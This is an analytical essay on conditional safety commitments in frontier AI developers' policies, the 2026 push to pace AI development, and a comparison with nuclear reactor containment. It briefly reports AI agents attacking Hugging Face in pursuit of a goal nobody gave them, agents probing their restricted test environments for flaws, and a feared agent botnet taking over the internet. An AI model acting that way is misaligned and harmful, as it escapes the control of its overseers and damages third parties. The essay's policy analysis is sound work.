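To account for careless rivals, several frontier developers have included conditional commitments in their safety policies, which are safety promises whose strength depends on what competitors do. These commitments can keep a careful company from losing a race to a careless one, but they can also let a company relax its safeguards because it has misjudged a competitor.

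### Anthropic's policy

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped the promise in February 2026 because, as the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains, a pause by one developer while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic expects that the least careful developers would then set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

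This is the backfire claim, although Anthropic says only that it could happen and acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. The claim depends on how much a pause would reduce Anthropic's chance of arriving first and how much more dangerous its competitors are, but Anthropic gives no estimate of either.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

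- **Anthropic is ahead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does.
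- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything. This applies to all models.

The commitment for when Anthropic is ahead makes sense if only the winner's system matters, because a developer with a long lead can slow down without losing much of its chance of winning. But Anthropic has not committed to delaying in a close race with one careless competitor, even if all the others are careful. In such a race, a lone pause is most likely to backfire, but companies are also most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

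Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, normally with the approval of its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. If the company justifies going ahead largely by the danger from other developers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report too. In that case, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It can redact the public version but must disclose each redaction.

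Anthropic makes one safety guarantee that does not depend on its rivals. It promises to keep or improve its current protections against its models helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For AI that can automate research, it plans measures such as logging all critical development work, but does not guarantee how safe the models will be.

### OpenAI's clause

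OpenAI added its own condition when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides, according to The Decoder. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

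The trigger is narrower than Anthropic's because a rival has to release something. A suspicion about a rival's unreleased research is not enough.

The condition about overall risk is much easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards may stop very few of them. But a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's systems easier to control. Suppose a rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that its own risk rises from 10% to 20%. If the two risks are independent, total risk rises from 37% to 44%. That increase is not negligible, so under its own clause OpenAI should not relax safeguards against loss of control.

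### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition. In the February 2025 version, the company presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures, so rivals can trigger the condition by doing nothing. Internal safety councils oversee these decisions. The company says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but it does not promise to announce when it has left out a measure because of its rivals. The framework also sets no minimum level of protection that the company would keep if rivals did not adopt similar measures.

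Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on rivals less obviously. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and Meta could not reduce the danger. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same, Meta's model may no longer count as unique. Meta could then continue developing it without making or announcing an exception.

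A leadership team decides whether Meta releases a model. Meta sets a partial minimum standard by promising not to release a model that would give attackers significant help, even if the model would not enable an attack by itself. But a rival's release could also reduce how much help Meta's model adds to what attackers already have.

### How one mistake can lower both companies' safeguards

Suppose companies A and B each block 90% of attempts to misuse their models, and their commitments allow each to drop to its rival's level. A wrongly concludes that B blocks only 80%, perhaps because of an unusual failure in a test, and lowers its own level to 80%. B correctly sees that A now blocks 80% and does the same. When A checks again, B really does block 80%, so A never discovers its mistake. Both companies now let through twice as many attempts as before, although neither wanted to be less careful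 than the other.

Repeated mistakes are worse because they add up. Companies may notice a competitor's failures more easily than its hidden precautions. If each company underestimates the other by five percentage points at every check and then matches that estimate, A drops to 85%, then B to 80%, A to 75% and B to 70%.

A fixed floor of 85% would stop both companies from falling below that level, however badly they misjudged each other. The drawback is that a careful company would bear the burden of meeting it even if its rival really had abandoned its safeguards.

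A published trigger can prevent the first step if A has to announce its reason for relaxing and wait for a reply. B can then show that it still blocks 90%, which leaves A with no grounds to relax. This works only if B is willing to provide the evidence and A accepts it. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a change publicly before making it, but does not promise to wait for a reply.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would also help if both companies made it. Suppose each must stay at least one point above the other when it relaxes. After its first mistake, A drops to 81%. B can then drop to 82%, but A cannot relax further because its new level would have to be above 82%. Repeated mistakes still push both levels down, because each company stays above only the level it believes its rival has.

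The table gives the levels for A and B, in that order, with the companies taking turns to check and A going first.

| Rule for both companies | After one 10-point mistake by A | After four checks, each five points too low |
|---|---|---|
| May match the rival | 80%, 80% | 75%, 70% |
| Must stay one point above the rival | 81%, 82% | 78%, 74% |
| May match the rival, but not below 85% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |
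| Must publish the reason and accept the rival's proof | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments work differently when the company does not know what its rival is doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival released a dangerous system. Anthropic has to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that they are careful, so without that evidence it has no duty to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to be sure which situation it is in.

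### Whether a promise should yield to competition

An Anthropic executive defended the new policy to TIME, Semafor reported, by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred responding flexibly to binding itself in advance. On this view, a lone pause gives the lead to less careful developers without making their systems any safer. The defence is strongest if those developers are much more dangerous than Anthropic. In Gan's model of three equally dangerous labs, one lab's restraint lowers total risk even though the others carry on.

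Critics think a safety promise is most valuable under competitive pressure, which is when Anthropic's promise now gives way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had already criticized OpenAI's clause in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

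Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the dropped promise among reasons to doubt Anthropic, in a list thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company in some way, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. thezvi agrees they did, but thinks legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

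Anthropic's conduct suggests that its unconditional promise also provided little assurance, since the company withdrew it before any competitor had tested it. Anthropic could have addressed the problem it described without dropping the whole promise, by keeping the duty to pause unless it had clear evidence that a careless competitor was about to overtake it. This would have allowed for cases where a pause might backfire, while requiring Anthropic to prove that the exception applied.

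### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose halting training.

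The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. It would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. The other two steps depend on agreement with others. In the second, developers in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit how fast AI could advance unchecked. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify that everyone complied.

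Letting evaluators in takes little development time, so Anthropic could do it alone with almost no risk of backfiring. It would not slow development by itself, though. Limits on speed would, but Amodei wanted other developers to accept them too. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to begin setting voluntary standards while they waited for laws. He also supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft, to keep China from overtaking during a slowdown.

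Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), but he did not commit the company to a specific limit on speed. Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would fall well short of Amodei's proposal, because it would delay release but not development.

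Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed the weaker measures that followed. After Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, he called their commitment to internal controls and several layers of audits "a significant positive step", but did not mention slowing down. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces his post.

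### The White House Accord

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
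3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to publish what the auditors find. The auditors check whether the controls work as intended, not whether they are strong enough. In the example of A and B, a company that deliberately lowered its safeguards from 90% to 80% could still pass, as long as the weaker safeguards worked as intended.

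Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually become a common minimum. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law, but said they were committed to the layers either way. So although the Accord is voluntary, it does not excuse a company from its commitments because a rival fails to keep its own.

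### What the companies have done since

Anthropic began carrying out its own step within five weeks. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

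METR can also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

As of mid-October, OpenAI had promised a matching step but had not yet taken it. If it lets evaluators publish on similar terms, each company will have better evidence of how careful the other is, which will make a mistake like A's less likely.

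Anthropic has also made progress on a plan that does not depend on competitors. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that on 6 October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The goal was to match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal.

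Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. The summary does not specify which part. If Anthropic has decided that one of its models is highly capable, its commitments to delay could now apply, depending on how close and how careful its competitors are.

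Anthropic made a larger sacrifice that month. It postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said the delay was meant to give the company time to improve its alignment work and protect its model weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

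The effect on Anthropic's research may be smaller. By Gan's formula, stopping all research for six weeks at the start of an 18-month race would delay the end by a little over two weeks, and Anthropic postponed only one model. Still, the decision is evidence against the suggestion, which Semafor attributes to Amodei and Hassabis, that no company can slow down without help from regulators, though it does not show that a company could sustain a year-long stop.

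In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards a law he wants. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. Regulators could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. A federal law of this kind would prevent an American company from relaxing its safeguards to match an American rival. It would not bind developers in China, and Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

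## Reactor containment as a comparison

People who want AI developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it often point to nuclear power. Reactor containment is the sealed, pressure-resistant structure around a reactor that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Some countries required it, or improvements to it, decades before others did, so their experience shows whether a safety requirement in some countries made reactors elsewhere more dangerous.

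### What a containment does when a core melts

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. This heat is about 7% of full power at shutdown and falls to about 0.5% after a day. If too little water reaches the core, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen. The fuel then melts and releases radioactive gases and particles, including iodine-131 and caesium-137.

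The energy company Fortum's Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland has several barriers, starting with the metal cladding of the fuel rods, then the reactor pressure vessel, then a gas-tight steel containment. A severe meltdown destroys the cladding and may breach the vessel or its pipes, so the containment has to hold whatever escapes. Water sprays or ice condense the steam and lower the pressure. Meanwhile, particles settle, iodine dissolves in the water, and half of the remaining iodine-131 decays every eight days.

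A containment doesn't prevent a meltdown, and it can fail if steam builds up too much pressure, hydrogen explodes or molten fuel melts through the floor. A filtered vent reduces the risk of failure from steam pressure by releasing gas through a filter before the structure breaks. Switzerland's rules require the filter to catch at least 99.9% of radioactive particles and 99% of iodine, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

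### How the United States came to require it

The US government had a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Early protection against accidents relied mostly on distance. In 1950 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the nuclear programme, proposed an empty zone around each reactor. Its radius in miles was a hundredth of the square root of the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. For a reactor the size of the one that later melted at Three Mile Island, the radius would be nearly 17 miles. A zone that size around the plant would have included Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania, which is about ten miles away.

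Containment allowed reactors to be built closer to people. General Electric housed an experimental submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet across, and power companies that wanted plants near their customers adopted the idea. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history on a personal website, says the AEC's early siting criteria assumed that the containment building would hold. In the mid-1960s the AEC's advisers realised that the molten core of a much larger reactor might break through, so the agency put more emphasis on emergency cooling. It added containment to its general design criteria in 1971, when American power companies were already building it routinely.

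The AEC was not an especially strict regulator. It also had to promote nuclear power, and the NRC writes that the AEC damaged its credibility on safety by giving priority to its military and promotional work. The AEC could require containment fairly easily because companies got permission to build near cities in return. An AI developer that has to delay a model for safety tests usually gets no comparable benefit.

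### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979. President Carter's commission on the accident estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, along with a much larger amount of noble gases, which disperse quickly and do not build up in the body. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 released about three million times as much iodine-131. The table also includes UNSCEAR's 2013 ranges for Fukushima, where three cores melted in 2011. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion radioactive decays per second.

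| Accident | Containment | Iodine-131 released (PBq) | Caesium-137 released (PBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Full, and it held | about 0.0006 | negligible |
| Fukushima | Small, and it leaked | 100–500 | 6–20 |
| Chernobyl | None over the core | about 1,760 | about 85 |

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction. It had strong compartments around some of its pipes, but only an ordinary industrial hall above the core. Lacking a full containment made the release worse, but that explains only part of the difference from Three Mile Island. At Three Mile Island the chain reaction stopped within seconds, and decay heat damaged the core over several hours. At Chernobyl the power surged out of control because the chain reaction sped up as the cooling water turned to steam, and explosions tore the core open. The graphite then burned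 for days, and the fire carried radioactive material high into the air. A Western containment might not have survived those explosions.

Water also helped at Three Mile Island by trapping most of the iodine before the gas could escape. Much of what did get out left through pipes that carried reactor water into a neighbouring building, not through the containment walls. The walls withstood a hydrogen burn inside the containment about ten hours into the accident.

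Fukushima is in some ways a fairer comparison with Three Mile Island, because decay heat melted the fuel in both accidents. Fukushima's containments leaked, and the plant released over 100,000 times as much iodine. But it also lost electrical power for days, while the operators at Three Mile Island restored cooling within a day. The three accidents are good evidence that a containment can keep a meltdown from becoming a regional disaster, but they don't reliably show how much it reduces the release.

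### Rules that other countries did not share

Around 1970 Finland ordered two VVER-440 reactors from the Soviet Union for Loviisa. Early versions of this design had no full containment, but the Finnish authorities insisted on it. Fortum says the plant has Soviet reactors and turbines, Western safety systems, and a steel containment with ice condensers made under licences from the American company Westinghouse. The units started up in 1977 and 1980. The reactors remained usable with the extra safety features, and engineers later raised their output by 9.7%, according to World Nuclear News' *Twenty more years for Loviisa plant*.

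The Soviet Union continued to build reactors without full containment for itself and its allies, but it had done so before Finland objected, so those reactors are not evidence of a backfire. In 1980 it started up its first VVER-1000, a larger model with full containment. The work at Loviisa may have given Soviet engineers useful experience, but it is hard to know whether they would have adopted full containment anyway.

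The European Union later went further and made countries close reactors it considered impossible to bring up to standard. Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania shut eight between 2002 and 2009 as a condition of joining. Nuclear Engineering International lists them as six early VVER-440s and two RBMKs at Ignalina in Lithuania. World Nuclear News' *EU advised to take stock of decommissioning contributions* describes all eight as "non-upgradeable". The EU gave the three countries €2.85 billion between 1999 and 2013 to help pay for the closures, according to WISE International, a group critical of nuclear power.

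The EU's condition did not bind Russia. The World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* gives an undated count of 16 early Soviet reactors still running, one in Armenia and 15 in Russia. Russia has since closed several of its RBMKs. The EU's rule was far from universal, but closing the reactors it covered did not make the others more dangerous.

Some electricity generation probably moved abroad. Lithuania went from exporting power to importing more than half of what it used, partly from Russia. If Russian RBMKs had generated more to supply it, some of the danger would have moved to Russia. But reactors cost so little to run that operators normally keep them close to full power anyway, so the additional electricity probably came mostly from other kinds of power station.

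Filtered vents spread unevenly too. Sweden completed its first in 1985 at Barsebäck, and Germany, France, Finland and Switzerland also decided to install them in the 1980s or early 1990s. Japan did not require them until its new safety standards of July 2013, after the Fukushima accident. Sweden's earlier adoption made Japanese reactors neither safer nor more dangerous. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2017), says reliable venting may be crucial in a severe accident, especially where the containment is small for the reactor's power. Filters at Fukushima would have helped only with gas that went through the vents, and much of the release escaped by other routes.

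Even a disaster may not make a good safeguard universal. In 2012, the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for U.S. reactors like those at Fukushima. The commissioners ordered stronger vents the next year but never required filters.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which one country's containment rule made another country's reactors more dangerous. It could happen in principle if, for instance, a strict country's manufacturers lost export orders to a cheaper supplier whose reactors were less safe. But reactors are like the earlier case in which any developer's system can cause a catastrophe, because Finland's place in the order of countries building reactors did not affect how likely a Soviet reactor was to melt down.

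### When coal replaces nuclear power

Nuclear safety rules can still cause deaths if power companies respond by burning coal. Coal plants kill people through air pollution even when they operate normally. In a 2007 study of European electricity, Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces around eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal power would cause about 200 deaths annually at that rate.

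A rough calculation shows how easily a containment rule could backfire in this way. Suppose a reactor without containment has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that eventually kills 4,000 people, the figure UN agencies gave in 2005 for those most exposed to Chernobyl. That is an expected 0.4 deaths a year, of which containment would prevent 0.36 if it were 90% effective. The rule then does more harm than good if it causes companies to replace just 0.2% of their reactors with coal. Using an estimate of 16,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl across Europe raises that threshold only to about 0.7%.

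The accident probability is invented, and the calculation leaves out evacuations and abandoned land, which did enormous damage around Chernobyl. It also assumes that coal is the alternative. Still, the difference between 0.4 deaths and 200 is so large that the argument would hold even if the numbers changed considerably.

There is evidence that the switch to coal happens. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned power company, shut two nuclear plants because of safety concerns. The economist Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants in the region replaced most of the lost power, and that babies born afterwards in the most affected counties weighed less. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, though that policy was a ban on nuclear power,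 not a requirement to make it safer. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million air-pollution deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Their figure indicates how many lives could be at stake if safety rules held nuclear power back, but it doesn't measure how much the rules held it back.

Researchers disagree about how much of the cost of nuclear plants comes from safety rules. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly changing American requirements had quadrupled the cost of a plant, on top of inflation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that the cost of containment buildings in the United States more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but that safety regulation explained only part of the increase. They also found that over half of the rise in total plant costs from 1976 to 1987 came from expenses such as supervising labour. South Korea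 lowered its construction costs over several decades while building reactors with containment, which suggests that requiring containment does not have to make nuclear power uneconomic. Cohen's argument is more convincing against rules that changed during a plant's construction than against the containment requirement itself.

Weak safety can also drive countries away from nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany sped up its phase-out within months of Fukushima. A containment structure that prevents a large release of radioactive material may therefore preserve more nuclear generation than its cost discourages.

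The coal example shows why it matters what replaces a regulated activity, but its numbers don't apply to AI. In the example, coal is about 500 times as deadly as a reactor without containment. If a regulated AI developer's system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before the rule, a rival's system could be at most ten times as dangerous, since no probability can exceed 100%. Displacement would have to be much higher than 0.2% for such a rule to backfire.

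### Russell's comparison

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell has used containment to argue for AI safety since at least 2014. In a comment on the website Edge that year, quoted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he called aligning AI with human values an intrinsic part of the field, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research". He also said that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

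In fusion, containment means confining extremely hot gas, which the reaction needs to continue, so builders attempt it without being forced to. An ordinary reactor, which splits atoms, can generate electricity without a containment building, as Soviet reactors did for years. Russell's early version therefore fits safety work that an AI system needs in order to be useful, while the case for regulation concerns safeguards that a developer could skip and still sell its product.

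By 2023 he was using the fission version. He told *Radio Davos*, the World Economic Forum's podcast, that developing AI more capable than people without knowing how to control it was like developing nuclear power, saying "We can't figure out how to do this containment thing", and going ahead "with uncontained explosions". Later he responded to the complaint that it is hard to stop language models from misbehaving. He said that nobody would accept that excuse from a nuclear plant operator, and that a company should not release a system that cannot follow the rules.

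That year he also defended people who warn about AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying it is "not anti-physics" to point out that nuclear plants could explode without enough care. When asked in 2026 about Amodei's proposal to slow down, he made a similar argument about releasing AI systems. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he describes a "barrier across the track" that a developer may cross only after showing that its system has the necessary safety properties. His examples are aeroplanes and medicines.

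Others have also compared AI to nuclear power. A former safety lead at OpenAI wants AI regulated like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a frontier release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Some cite nuclear accidents instead. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell told Gilman that the head of one AI company expects governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and regards that as the best case. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also warns of such a disaster (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

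Russell's argument is about what a developer owes the public, not whether a safeguard can itself create danger. It is a good reply to a company that says the requirements are too difficult to meet. But a company that cites competition can accept the whole argument and still say that stopping would leave AI development to someone worse. The history of reactors helps answer this second company only to the extent that AI resembles reactors.

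### Local and global harm

Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, but the worst effects were in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. A containment building around a Finnish reactor protects Finns from that reactor even if reactors in other countries have no containment. A country that makes its own AI safe may still suffer the full effects of a catastrophe caused by a rival's system, so acting alone protects it less.

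That difference makes the rule somewhat less beneficial, which supports the shortfall claim. Two reactor accidents do roughly twice the harm of one, so preventing either always helps. But if any single AI catastrophe would kill everyone, preventing one helps only if no other system causes one. The difference does not support the backfire claim, because the rival's system was already a danger before the rule.

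### A prize for being first

The second country to build a power reactor gets as much electricity from it as the first country got from its own. No country expected its first civilian plant to give it lasting control over the others, although governments competed for prestige and Cold War motives helped persuade Congress to open nuclear technology to private companies.

In making plutonium for bombs, by contrast, the race seems to have reduced safety. The United States built its wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, without containment buildings. It was still running a plutonium reactor there without a full containment in 1986, 15 years after the AEC had made containment a design requirement for power plants. The race was probably not the only cause, since secrecy and the remote site also help explain the difference.

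Britain's experience is more encouraging, because it added a safeguard while racing to build a bomb and lost little time. It was hurrying to build two plutonium reactors at Windscale, cooled by air that went straight up a chimney. When construction was well under way, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters at the top, which colleagues called his follies. Britain still tested its first bomb in 1952, and when one of the reactors caught fire in 1957, the filters trapped much of the radioactive dust.

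Civilian reactor builders had hardly any lead over rivals that a containment rule could have used up. AI developers are closer to the bomb-makers in this respect, so the absence of any known backfire among civilian reactors is weak evidence about displacement in AI.

### Known and unknown physics

Nuclear engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will produce after shutdown. Swiss rules require filtered vents to be able to release steam equivalent to between 0.8% and 1% of the reactor's thermal power, about the decay heat left several hours after shutdown. AI developers have no comparable formula for how much strain a more capable model will put on their safeguards.

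*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes nuclear plants as dramatically simpler to manage than AI that is smarter than people. One reason to agree is that AI can search its containment for weak points, which molten fuel can't do. In September, OpenAI had AI agents probe its own restricted environments, and they found flaws that people had missed. A test that one model passes may therefore be poor evidence about the next model.

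But the early reactor builders did not have complete knowledge either. They relied on containment for more than a decade before they understood that a large molten core might break through it. The containment buildings were still worth having, and the discovery led to better cooling. Regulators can reasonably require an imperfect safeguard of AI developers, provided that they do not treat it as proof of safety or let developers take bigger risks because of it.

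### Whether there is a safeguard to require

Finland could require a reactor containment because Westinghouse already knew how to make one, but no AI company can buy a reliable method for controlling a system more capable than people. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a message to a safety engineering mailing list, Chambers (2024) quotes Russell as admitting at a meeting in Paris in July 2024, "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving."

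Requiring a developer to install an existing safeguard delays release by a fairly predictable amount of time, but forbidding release until someone invents the safeguard imposes a pause of unknown length. Russell would accept such a pause, since he thinks developers should not build these systems until they can control them. But displacement matters most when one developer pauses for a long time, and the comparison with reactors doesn't help estimate how much displacement would occur.

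His barrier would also come too late for some accidents. A reactor's containment has to be in place before startup, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, before their release was being considered. The closest existing equivalents to containment are measures applied while a model is training or working inside the company, such as cutting off its internet access and monitoring what it does. These are much less reliable than a steel shell, but developers can use them now. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs suggests a burden closer to that of Cockcroft's filters than to that of halting development.

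## Whether a safety measure can create the danger

Some defenders of one-sided rules reject the backfire claim without looking at any model or figure. A law that makes one company test its AI builds nothing dangerous, they argue, so nobody can blame the law if another company's untested system causes a catastrophe. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The danger comes from building and running hazardous AI systems.
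2. A safety requirement does not build or run any system.
3. So a safety requirement is not a source of the danger.
4. So if a rival's unsafe system causes a catastrophe, the source is the rival's conduct and not the requirement.

Some safety requirements do involve running a dangerous system, because developers have to run a system to test it. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A law that demanded more tests of hacking ability would create more opportunities for that kind of accident. But the reactor and the agents were dangerous before anyone tested them, and many other requirements, such as protecting model weights from theft, don't involve running a system at all. Apart from testing, the argument that a requirement doesn't run anything is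 sound, but it proves less than its defenders need.

### Source, effect and blame

Suppose a city closes an unsafe bridge, so people cross the river by ferry instead. The ferry's owner lets too many passengers on board, and the ferry sinks. The overloaded ferry is the source of the deaths. Whether closing the bridge led to more deaths overall also depends on how likely the bridge was to collapse and how many people would have been on it. Most of the blame belongs to the owner, but the city deserves some if its officials knew that the ferry was the only other way across and that the owner ignored the passenger limit.

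The argument about AI identifies only the source of the danger. It can't show whether the requirement raises or lowers total risk, because its premises don't cover how rivals behave with or without the requirement. In the earlier two-developer example, the strong rule built no AI system, yet it raised total risk if it reduced the leader's chance of arriving first by more than half.

The premises do matter for blame, since people usually blame whoever did the dangerous thing more than whoever gave them the opportunity. But they don't fully excuse the lawmakers. If advisers had warned that the rule would put a reckless company in the lead, and the lawmakers passed it without checking the warning, the lawmakers would deserve some blame for a catastrophe the company caused.

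Opponents of a rule can make the reverse mistake of excusing the rival's carelessness because the rule would raise total risk. The added risk is a good reason not to pass the rule, but it doesn't make the carelessness any more excusable.

### When someone else will do it anyway

Philosophers have argued for decades about people who refuse to do harm that others will then do in their place. Bernard Williams describes two such cases in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). In one, George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably do the research faster.

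In the other case, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

George's situation resembles that of a careful AI company. If the company withdraws, a less careful one may take its place and go faster. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams objects that consequentialism makes people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He calls this negative responsibility, and thinks it ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

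Williams denies that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot. Pedro has intentions of his own, and if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. A company that skipped its safety tests and blamed a law that binds its competitor would be making the same false excuse.

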